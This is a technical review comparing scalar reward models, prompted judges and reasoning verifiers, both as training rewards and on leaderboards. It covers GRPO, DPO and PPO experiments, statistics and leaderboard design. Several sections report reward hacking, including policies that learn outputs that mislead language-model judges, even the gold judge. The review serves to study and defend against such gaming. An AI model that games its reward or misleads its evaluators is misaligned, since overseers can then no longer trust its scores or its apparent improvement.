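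| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar, 3B | 30.5 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 42.6 |
| Generative, 3B, probability | 31.4 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Generative, 3B, wins in the group | 36.4 | 8.8 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Scalar, 8B | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
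| Generative, 8B, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative, 8B, wins in the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |

The first three tests consist of chat requests, MMLU-Redux is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MATH-500 has 500 competition problems.

Compared with the scalar reward, the smaller generative model's probabilities raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by only 0.9 points, while its win counts raised it by 5.9. Its win counts even did slightly better than the larger generative model's probabilities. The researchers repeated the experiments with policies that answered without reasoning, which makes 20 comparisons between each generative reward and the scalar model. The probability reward did better in 14 of them and averaged 0.5 points higher across all 20. The win-count reward did better in all 20, by an average of 3.8 points.

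Two other results show that the probability reward added little. With the smaller model, a version without the judge's reasoning scored 32.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a point higher than the version with it. SimPO, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a reward model, scored 31.2, higher than the policy trained with the small scalar model and almost as high as the one trained with the small generative model's probabilities.

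The generative model learned from HelpSteer3's written explanations of the preferences, while the scalar model saw only which response people preferred. This advantage is realistic, since a scalar model has no obvious way to use an explanation, but it means that the experiment did not isolate the effect of the model type.

Language models also grade the three chat tests, so a policy trained by a language model judge may have learned to write answers that such judges score highly. That probably does not explain the whole advantage of win counts, because they also beat the scalar model on tests with fixed answers, by an average of 2.2 points on MMLU-Redux and 3.4 on MATH-500, compared with 5.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.6 on WildBench. A single score on MATH-500 has a standard error of about 2 points, so each result on that test is weak evidence, though win counts did better in all four.

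More seriously, the main comparison has no policy trained on win counts from the scalar model. The scalar model's scores already rank the group, so counting wins would have taken no extra calls. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the generative model's better ranking and how much from replacing scores with ranks.

The generative rewards also used more computation. Asking the judge about each pair eight times and taking a majority vote raised the small model's AlpacaEval 2 result from 36.4 to 37.8, but took about eight times as much computation for judging. In experiments that instead compared responses with fixed references, using 8 or 16 references gave substantial gains, but performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256.

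### Preference labels for offline training

DPO avoids the problem of turning verdicts into rewards, because the evaluator only has to pick the better of two responses. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used DPO in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on labels from different evaluators. Their own evaluator, STEP-GRM, is a reasoning verifier that lists criteria, compares the responses on each one and then picks a winner. During STEP-GRM's training, a separate model also checked its verdict on each criterion.

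The accuracy column in the next table is the average of the RewardBench and RM-Bench scores. We assume that the Skywork and RubricRM models that labelled the training data are the same versions as those in the paper's accuracy comparison.

| Evaluator that labelled the pairs | Kind | Accuracy | Policy's average win rate | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 40.3 | 36.2 |
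| STEP-GRM, 8B | Reasoning verifier | 81.5 | 48.8 | 42.1 |
| Skywork | Scalar | 80.6 | 47.1 | 41.5 |
| STEP-GRM, 4B | Reasoning verifier | 79.7 | 46.9 | 41.2 |
| ArmoRM | Scalar | 79.1 | 42.2 | 38.1 |
| RubricRM | Reasoning verifier | 76.3 | 47.1 | 41.3 |
| Language model | Prompted judge | – | 37.7 | 33.4 |

The best verifier led the best scalar model by 1.7 points on average, but by only 0.6 after correction for length. ArmoRM was more accurate than RubricRM, but the policy trained on ArmoRM's labels did much worse than the one trained on RubricRM's. Training on the prompted judge's labels made the policy worse, although this result is for one judge and one set of instructions.

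Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain from STEP-GRM to its more reliable reasoning. Their accuracy tests suggest that rewarding only the correct final verdict can damage the reasoning. With that reward alone, final accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent, while accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6 to 54.3. The full method raised accuracy on individual criteria to 65.8. But the policy comparison omits the verifier trained on final verdicts alone, so it cannot show whether better reasoning produced better policies.

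DPO also uses a fixed set of pairs, while in reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing new responses and can learn to exploit the evaluator's errors on them. An evaluator that labels fixed pairs well may therefore fail as a reward in GRPO.

### True-or-false verdicts against ratings

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether judges train better policies with true-or-false verdicts on each criterion or with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings had produced fewer ties, but GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts.

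The researchers trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B, which was not used in training, graded the trained policies on four tests. This gave 16 comparisons between the two formats, eight for each judge.

Ratings produced the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, because if the two formats were equally good and the comparisons independent, one or the other would win at least 10 of 16 about 45 per cent of the time. The average gain was 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In 11 comparisons, the difference was no larger than the sum of the two results' standard deviations. Ratings scored higher in four of the other five.

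With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings won seven of eight comparisons, with an average gain of 1.1 points, despite their lower accuracy. An organiser who chose the format by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that usually trained the worse policy. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ratings won only three of eight, so finer scores seem to help mainly when the judge can use them meaningfully.

The training gain could have come from finer rewards, which produce fewer ties, from more stable rewards, or from both. Zhang and colleagues also judged the same responses five times and tried stricter and more lenient instructions. In seven of eight settings, ratings were more stable than true-or-false verdicts on both measures.

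Putting the judge's verdict before its explanation gave the best or joint-best result in 12 of 16 settings. Compared with the usual order, explanation first, it raised scores by an average of 1.8 points with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and by less than 0.1 points with GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

Checking all the criteria in one call saves computation, but in all eight settings it increased the share of groups with equal rewards. Policies trained this way did better than those trained with separate checks in only six of 16 comparisons.

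All these results come from small policies, which a language model graded with the same kind of criteria that the judges had used in training. The experiment shows that a judge's format can affect its value as a reward, but it included no scalar model, so it doesn't show whether either format is better than a scalar score.

### Judges fitted to a gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied the effects of much longer training. Their main concern was *reward hacking*, in which a policy learns to raise its reward without improving its responses as the developers intended.

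To detect when a policy exploits its judge's errors, the researchers needed a standard that the policy was not directly trained on. They chose GPT-OSS-120B as a *gold judge*, whose verdicts count as correct by definition. It rated responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these ratings. If a policy's reward from the small judge rises while its score from the gold judge falls, the policy is exploiting the small judge's errors.

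The non-reasoning judges learned to output a rating immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning traces and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded ratings close to the gold judge's. For both kinds, the policy's reward was the expected rating. Three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

Before training the policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 new examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values in the table are alpha multiplied by 100, not percentages of correct verdicts.

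| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's traces | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
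| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's traces | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, 87.8 against 85.9, though a difference this small could be noise in a sample of 738 examples. A leaderboard based on agreement would have ranked the 14-billion-parameter judge higher. But policies trained with it eventually got worse by the gold judge's scores, while policies trained with the smaller reasoning judge kept improving.

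Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking and let the policy reach a higher peak first, but they did not prevent it. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge criteria written by the gold judge made it the most accurate judge in the table, but policies trained with it still exploited it. Penalizing the policy for moving too far from its starting point did not prevent reward hacking either.

The amount of reasoning mattered more. The three 8-billion-parameter judges trained on the gold judge's traces wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning. Policies learned to satisfy the 43-token judge fastest, but they also exploited it most. The 200-token judge produced stronger policies, and the 982-token judge produced the strongest on average. Longer reasoning also raised agreement, so this comparison alone does not separate the effect of reasoning length from that of agreement.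 The 14-billion-parameter judges partly separate them, because they had high agreement without any reasoning and still failed.

Training a verifier also worked better than prompting the original Qwen3 model to act as a reasoning judge, which improved the policies very little. The gold judge's traces seem to have been essential, since verifiers that learned to reason without them had similar agreement but produced policies that hacked the reward.

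However, the policies earned their high scores by learning to produce outputs that mislead language model judges, including the gold judge, rather than by giving better answers. The rise in the gold judge's scores was therefore also a form of reward hacking. It shows that the reasoning judges imitated the gold judge well enough for the policies to exploit its weaknesses as well as satisfy its preferences, but not that people would prefer the trained policies.

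The outputs misled other judges too. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4 and DeepSeek-R1 89.2. Evaluating a policy with a language model other than the training judge is therefore not enough to rule out reward hacking, since the two may share weaknesses.

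Liu and colleagues also trained policies with pairwise judges. The fine-tuned reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 90.0 per cent for the judge without reasoning. As before, only the policy trained with the reasoning judge continued to do well according to the gold judge, and its outputs misled the judges. Training took about six times as long as it did on the same hardware with judges that rated each response separately, so the researchers did not run larger pairwise experiments.

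Even rating responses separately took a lot of computing. Training normally used 32 Nvidia A100 processors for the policy and another 32 for the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took 120 hours, or about 7,700 processor-hours, half of them for judging.

Liu and colleagues did not test a scalar model with a linear head. Their non-reasoning judges are used in nearly the same way, since they read a single response and return a number without writing any reasoning. Scalar models could plausibly fail in the same way, but this experiment does not measure how soon or how badly.

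### Reward hacking with scalar models

Other tests show that scalar models have weaknesses a policy could exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open scalar models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs in which one response was sound and the other was altered to attract a high score. The models scored the sound response higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs, with ties counted as failures.

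Results on some kinds of altered response were much worse than these averages. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, one of the four public models that Razin and colleagues used to train policies, scored the sound response higher in only 21.4 per cent of pairs of one kind. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of pair. During training, one such weakness can matter more than a good average, because training rewards the policy for finding the weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

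Selection can also exploit an evaluator without any training. Wang, Gan and colleagues had evaluators choose the best response from up to 244 candidates, then scored the choices with a separate reward model trained on different preference data. They measured how far selection moved the results from ordinary sampling with

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where n is the number of candidates. Above a KL of 3, or about 54 candidates, choices by the standard evaluators began to score worse on the separate model. The scalar models looked strong to a reward model trained on the same data as the evaluators, but weaker to the separate one. However, the decline was not limited to scalar models. GRAM, a generative model that had first learned to write pairs of responses, largely avoided it, which suggests that its additional training helped.

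Developers can also train a scalar model to resist exploitation. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares ordinary scalar models with ones trained on examples designed to fool them. Policies trained with the more robust models stayed closer to the starting policy, and the judge, again a language model, preferred their responses. The benefit was larger than expected from the models' ordinary test scores. The smaller change in the policies does not depend on the judge, so it is separate evidence that they exploited the reward less.

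### Seventeen scalar models in PPO

The link between RewardBench 2 and training comes from a different experiment. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT separately with each of 17 scalar models, then averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests of general ability. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and an existing policy trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

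Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 generally produced weaker policies, but above a score of about 50, a higher score made little difference. The suitable reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO policy, and the best was slightly better. The lowest and highest scorers in that range would be many places apart on the leaderboard.

A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the two came from different lines of models, such as a Llama Instruct reward model used with a Tulu policy. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Some of the top-scoring reward models on the benchmark had one of these mismatches and did not help the policy much. Changing the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not close the gap.

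Best-of-n selection gave a very different result. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses each model selected from 16 candidates. The candidates came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the starting policy in the PPO runs. The reward models' problems in PPO may therefore arise because training changes the responses they score, although Malik and colleagues did not test this directly.

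The reported PPO results also favour the reward models, because Malik and colleagues saved each policy at several points in training and reported the best version. If a policy improves for a while and then begins to exploit its reward, the reported result leaves out the decline. Developers can also choose the best version if they have a reliable test for it, but they can learn little from these results about how long training can safely continue.

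None of the 17 evaluators was a generative judge. For practical reasons, Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 79.5 predicts how well it would work as a reward. PPO would also need the judge to give each response a numerical score, and the results of Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the method of producing that score could affect the policy more than the judge's size does.

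### What laboratories report

Developers' technical reports show which rewards they consider good enough for large models. For general chat training, *GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a mixture of fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. It describes the rules as precise but limited to what programmers can specify. It describes outcome reward models as efficient and stable, but easier to exploit than generative reward models, which give noisier signals.

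The report calls this noise higher "variance", meaning that the evaluator's judgments are inconsistent. This is different from the reward variance that Razin and colleagues found useful. *GLM-5* gives the comparison as the reason for combining rewards, but its account of chat training includes no experiment that trains a policy with each reward separately.

For mathematics, science and coding, GLM-5 used judges or other checks that marked each result only as right or wrong. It sampled 32 responses per prompt, which makes groups with equal rewards less common. If a policy solves a prompt 5 per cent of the time, about 19 per cent of groups of 32 would contain only failures, compared with 66 per cent of groups of eight.

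To train *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA arranged the responses to each prompt in a circle and had a generative judge compare each with the next. A group of 16 would need 16 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The judge gave both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and rated the strength of its preference from 1 to 6, so the reward kept more information than a win or loss. But each response was compared with only two others, so its reward depended more on its neighbours.

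*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) switched to comparing every pair of responses to get higher-quality signals. Its judge, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was trained to reason about both responses before scoring and ranking them. This is close to the win-count method that worked best for Wang, Zhu and colleagues, although the judge's scores also contribute to the reward. Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, so the choice suggests that NVIDIA's developers considered the more complete comparisons worth it.

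*Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that the policy's outputs quickly grew longer during training, mainly because it wrote more reasoning before its answer. No test of the judge would have revealed this problem. The judge saw only the answer, so the paper does not consider the growth reward hacking. To counter it, the paper adjusts the rewards to favour shorter outputs within each group, with an additional bonus for brevity only when the response is good. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes the same adjustment.

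*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers used a generative reward model for tasks whose results are hard to check automatically. The survey warns that developers often document such practices only partly. Their reports are good evidence that generative rewards work in large training runs, but weak evidence that scalar models would have done worse.

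### Where the findings agree

The clearest finding shared by the experiments is that small differences in accuracy do not predict which evaluator will train the better policy. This was true in GRPO, PPO and DPO, for both judges and scalar models. Accuracy is still useful for excluding weak candidates. The worst reward models in the PPO experiment produced worse policies, and the judge with the lowest agreement in Liu and colleagues' comparison was a poor reward.

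There is also good evidence that the form of the reward matters. Wang, Zhu and colleagues improved their policies substantially by changing how they used the same generative model's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains from finer ratings. NVIDIA's decision to compare every pair fits these results, although it was not a controlled experiment. The advantage of win counts over scalar scores is less certain, because nobody in these experiments trained a policy on ranks from a scalar model.

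The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Long reasoning helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment, made little difference to Wang, Zhu and colleagues' probability reward, and seemed to hurt Zhang and colleagues' small judge when it came before the verdict. These results are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when the judge has learned to do it well and the reward preserves what the judge found. Liu and colleagues' successful judges were trained on reasoning traces from a much stronger model, whereas Zhang and colleagues instructed ordinary models.

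*GLM-5*'s claim that generative rewards are harder to exploit needs the same qualification. Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges also generated their ratings as text, and policies exploited all of them. Long reasoning protected better against errors that the gold judge could detect, but did not protect against errors that it shared with the training judge.

The most useful missing experiment would train the same policy with a scalar model, a prompted judge and a reasoning verifier, fitted to the same preferences where possible. It would give each the same computing budget, include ranks from the scalar model and run long enough for reward hacking to appear. People would have to grade at least some of the results, because the policies that scored highest with language model judges had sometimes learned to mislead them.

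## Building and reading a mixed leaderboard

In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters ranks first and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a prompted judge, ranks fifth. The two models' average scores are 4.6 points apart, but the gap varies widely between domains.

| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scalar model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
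| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 75.5 | 9.1 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | 61.9 | 4.4 |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | 89.8 | −12.2 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 8.6 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 80.5 | 17.9 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 4.6 |

The average gives every domain one-sixth of the weight. Other weightings are just as defensible, and some of them change the order.

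| Weighting | Scalar model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Six equal domains | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Every prompt counts equally | 88.7 | 80.4 |
| Focus and Safety left out | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| Half for Math, a tenth for each other domain | 81.5 | 83.6 |

If Math gets more than about 40 per cent of the weight and the other five domains share the rest equally, Gemini takes the lead. Someone who needs an evaluator for mathematics should use the Math column instead of the average.

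The benchmark came out in June 2025 and both models date from that year, although Malik and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2026. The top scalar score has held up fairly well. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed the Skywork model at 84.1, compared with 71.0 and 70.1 for two 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifiers. Ai2 has stopped updating the leaderboard for the original RewardBench, where many of the top models had trained on contaminated data.

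Several newer benchmarks cover a single field. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests the judging of long research reports, and LEGALREWARDBENCH has 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks. On the legal pairs, Huang and colleagues found the opposite order for the same two models, with 81.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.9 for the Skywork model. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 86.9. Huang and colleagues suggest that scalar models lack good legal preference data. The tasks are also in Chinese, which may disadvantage the Llama-based Skywork model, since Skywork's scalar model of the same size built on Qwen3 scored 78.1.

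### Sampling error

A benchmark contains a limited number of prompts, and another set of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy p measured on n prompts, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

A score of 66.3 per cent on 160 prompts has a standard error of 3.7 points. The usual 95 per cent range, about two standard errors either way, runs from 59 to 74 per cent, which easily includes Gemini's 61.9.

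If Ties is treated like the other domains, each model's overall average has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The two smallest domains, Ties and precise instruction following, hold 14 per cent of the prompts but contribute more than two-thirds of the variance in the scalar model's average, so adding prompts there first would do the most to make the average more precise. The top model's 4.6-point lead is about three times its standard error of 1.5, so it is unlikely to be luck. The models in eighth to fifteenth place all score between 76.7 and 75.3, which is too close to rank them reliably.

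### Comparing models on the same prompts

The calculation above treats the two models as if each had answered its own set of prompts. They actually judged the same ones, and a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this. Prompts that both models get right, or both get wrong, give no information about which is better, so only the rest matter. If b is the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the difference in accuracy and its standard error are

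$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

McNemar's test asks how surprising the split between b and c would be if each of these prompts were a coin toss. The scores for precise instruction following correspond to 106 correct answers for the scalar model and 99 for Gemini. The evidence in that seven-prompt lead depends on how much their errors overlap. These are three possibilities:

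| Only scalar model right | Only Gemini right | Standard error | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33 | 5.3 points | 48% |
| 12 | 5 | 2.6 points | 14% |
| 7 | 0 | 1.6 points | 1.6% |

The accuracies are identical in all three rows, so a reader with only the leaderboard can't tell which row applies. The organisers can solve this by publishing every verdict. The Stanford collection already includes them for 1,824 items of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

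Pairing usually makes comparisons between judges more precise because their errors tend to be correlated. Kohli found that nine judges on RewardBench pairs supplied only about as much information as two independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. At that correlation, pairing reduces the standard error of a comparison between two similar judges by about a quarter.

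By the same reasoning, a test needs roughly 7.85q/d² prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, where q is the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two evaluators is right. For a difference of 3 points and a q of 20 per cent, that is about 1,700 prompts.

Verdicts on the two presentation orders of one pair are not separate items, so counting them separately makes the error look too small. For a weighted average, the simplest remedy is a bootstrap, which involves drawing prompts at random with replacement within each domain, keeping all the verdicts on a prompt together, recalculating the gap, and repeating this a few thousand times. Another problem is that 20 evaluators form 190 pairs, of which nine or ten would differ "significantly" by chance even if all 20 were equally good. The leaderboard can therefore show groups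 of evaluators that the test cannot separate instead of exact ranks.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A judge's rank can also depend on the kind of prompt it is tested on. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which checks correctness. They recommend testing every judge on at least one benchmark of each type.

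High correlations between benchmarks can hide such disagreements. Across 17 scalar models, Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. But three of the 17 were deliberately poor models, trained on preference data with the labels flipped. Both benchmarks score these three very low, but across the other 14 models the published scores have a correlation of only 0.46.

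### Checking the labels

An evaluator's score is its agreement with the labels, so readers need to know where the labels came from. In RewardBench 2, people checked every item in Math and Safety, but for Focus they checked the method used to produce wrong answers rather than every item. The Factuality labels depend most on language models, since Malik and colleagues kept only the items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed, with human spot checks.

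Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that they are right when their errors are correlated. Suppose each model is wrong on 20 per cent of true-or-false questions. If their errors were independent, 6 per cent of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli measured on one language task, 13 per cent would be. In that test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9 per cent of them.

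This filter might favour judges related to GPT-4o or Claude. A related judge may share the errors that remain in the labels and get credit for them. The filter also removed items on which Claude disagreed with GPT-4o, and a related judge may have done badly on those. The published scores are not enough to tell whether this happened. On Factuality, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7, but each of these scores could have been different without the filter.

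An organiser can test for an advantage directly:

1. Draw several hundred factuality items, including some that the filter removed, and have people check the facts without seeing the models' labels.
2. Score every evaluator against both sets of labels on the items that have both.
3. Compare the changes. If a related judge falls from 82 to 78 under the human labels and an unrelated one from 80 to 79, the estimated advantage is 3 points.
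4. Score the removed items separately, to see whether related judges do unusually badly on them.

Only items whose label changes contribute to the third step, so a sample of 50 would probably contain too few of them to be useful. A cheaper check is to relabel the items with two models from other developers and see whether the ranking changes.

Judges may also favour their own responses. Huang and colleagues tested this on pairs that included the judge's own response. They took the share of pairs in which the judge favoured that response and subtracted the share in which the label favoured it. Every result was negative, and they concluded that the judges did not systematically overrate their own work.

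However, that measure tends to be negative for any strong model. If the labels favour the judge's own response in 80 per cent of pairs and the judge is wrong 15 per cent of the time in either direction, it picks its own response in 71 per cent. The measure is then −9 points, even though the judge has no bias. It's better to compare two error rates: how often the judge picks its own response when the label is against it, and how often it rejects its own response when the label favours it.

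Scalar models need a similar check. Malik and colleagues scored responses from eight models to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked the output of their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models did. RewardBench 2 uses responses from many models partly for this reason.

Labels also limit how high a score can meaningfully go. When Huang and colleagues had 5 per cent of their pairs judged again, two people agreed on 83.9 per cent, not counting ties. Claude Opus 4.7 already scores higher, at 86.9. The check covered fewer than 70 pairs, so the limit is uncertain, but small differences near the top of that table may reflect the annotators' taste.

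### What each row should state

A score is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it. These fields are enough for a reader to judge whether two rows are comparable:

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Verdict format | Separate scores, choice of two, choice of four or ratings, and the score a guess would get |
| Instructions | The full text, and the data used to choose it |
| Presentation order | One random order or both, how they are combined, and the flip rate |
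| Ties | Credit for a tie, and the tie rate |
| Failed outputs | Number cut off, unreadable, refused or blocked, the output limit, and how they count |
| Tokens and cost | Tokens read and written per item, and the price with its date or the hardware |
| Model version | Exact release, numerical precision, sampling and reasoning settings, and dates of the run |
| Uncertainty | Standard error, and a link to the individual verdicts |

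Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if papers use different formats. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the Math and Safety items of RewardBench 2 and splits each choice among four responses into three pairwise comparisons, which raises the score for random guessing from 25 to 50 per cent. A judge that ranks the correct response first on 78 per cent of prompts, and prefers just one of the three wrong responses to it on the rest, would score 93 per cent on the pairwise comparisons. *Beyond Rubrics* keeps the choice among four and averages three runs, so putting both papers' scores in one column would mix results from different tests.

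Version names are equally important. The RIGHTDIFF paper (Chen et al., November 2026) identifies its GPT-4o judge as the August 2024 release, so readers can tell that the comparison is with an old model, which they couldn't from a row labelled only "GPT-4o". Even an exact name may not be enough, because providers sometimes change a hosted model without announcing it. Norman and colleagues give this warning about their own results from March and April 2026. To detect such changes, the organisers can rerun the old judges on a fixed set of about 200 prompts whenever they add a row. If a judge's verdicts have changed by more than they usually vary between runs, its row needs a new date and score.

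Put together, the work of building the table looks like this:

1. Write down what the ranking is for, and set the domain weights before seeing any results.
2. Choose the number of prompts from the smallest difference that would matter to users.
3. Label the responses with people or automatic checks where possible, and record who or what produced each label.
4. Fix each judge's instructions and output limit on separate prompts.
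5. Run every evaluator on the same items, in both orders for pairwise judges, and save the raw output.
6. Rank by the average over both orders, with half credit for ties and no credit for failed outputs.
7. Calculate paired intervals and group the evaluators that the test cannot separate.
8. Publish the individual verdicts with the fields above.

### One table, tracks or rankings by use

The simplest design is a single table with one main score and the other fields as columns. People will read it. One number is easy to remember and gives developers a common target. If the organisers fix the main score in advance, it also keeps each developer from advertising whichever measure it wins on. Readers can also see from a single table whether a small scalar model can replace an expensive judge, which is what many of them come to a mixed leaderboard to find out. The weakness of this design is that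 the order of the top rows may depend on how the score is weighted, a choice that few readers notice.

A second design puts scalar models, prompted judges and reasoning verifiers in separate tracks. Within a track, the evaluators take similar inputs and fail in similar ways, so the organisers need fewer compromises. This suits researchers who want to know whether a new training method improves verifiers. It is less useful to a buyer, who could read all three tracks without learning that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also don't fit well in any track, such as a language model that outputs only the probability of "Yes".

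The third design has a separate ranking for each use, such as grading models, best-of-n selection and training. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote both RewardBench papers, said in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that users should evaluate models on the "dimensions that matter most to them". This design matches the decision a user faces. But each ranking needs its own evidence, and for training that means many expensive runs whose results may hold for only one policy. With more rankings, nearly every developer could also come first in one.

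The best starting point for a public leaderboard is a single table with a filter for the kind of evaluator and weights that readers can change. The organisers should add a ranking for a particular use only when they have tested the evaluators in that use. This is practical for best-of-n, but probably not yet for training in general, because a reward model's value there depends heavily on the policy. In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, came from a different line of models than the policy, and training with it raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. The best policy, which averaged 60.7, was trained with a reward model that scored 55.6 but came from the same line as the policy.

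### Choosing among three evaluators

Suppose a team has the following invented results. All three evaluators judged the same 1,000 pairs, and failed outputs count as errors. The costs and times are based on the token counts and speeds from the example in "Measuring inference cost". The prompted judge has higher token prices and writes 50 tokens per verdict.

| | Scalar model | Prompted judge | Reasoning verifier |
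|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Separate scores | Choice of two | Reasoning, then choice of two |
| Accuracy, average of both orders | 80% | 84% | 86% |
| Right in both orders | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| Failed outputs | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Cost per 1,000 comparisons | $0.90 | $3.75 | $5.40 |
| Time per comparison | 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

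The verifier leads the prompted judge by 2 points, with a paired standard error of 1.1, so the test does not clearly show which is better. The scalar model has the lowest average accuracy, but it is level with the verifier when a judgment counts only if it is right in both orders.

**Grading models.** The team wants to know which of two finished models gives better answers to 500 prompts. Small differences in evaluator accuracy hardly matter here. If people would prefer model A on 60 per cent of prompts, and the evaluator is equally likely to err whichever model's answer they prefer, the measured win rate would be 56.8 per cent with the prompted judge and 57.2 per cent with the verifier.

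Uneven errors are far more harmful. Suppose the two models are equally good, and the verifier is wrong on 6 per cent of the prompts where A is better and 22 per cent of those where B is better. Its overall error rate is still 14 per cent, but A appears to win 58 per cent of the time. The team should therefore choose an evaluator with no connection to either model. If the prompted judge comes from the same developer as model A, that leaves the verifier, which can judge all 500 prompts in both orders for $5.40.

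In the pilot, people would compare the two models' answers to 200 of the prompts, and the team would calculate the verifier's error rate in each direction. With about 100 prompts on each side, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect the 16-point difference in the example. If the rates differ that much, the team needs another evaluator or more human grading.

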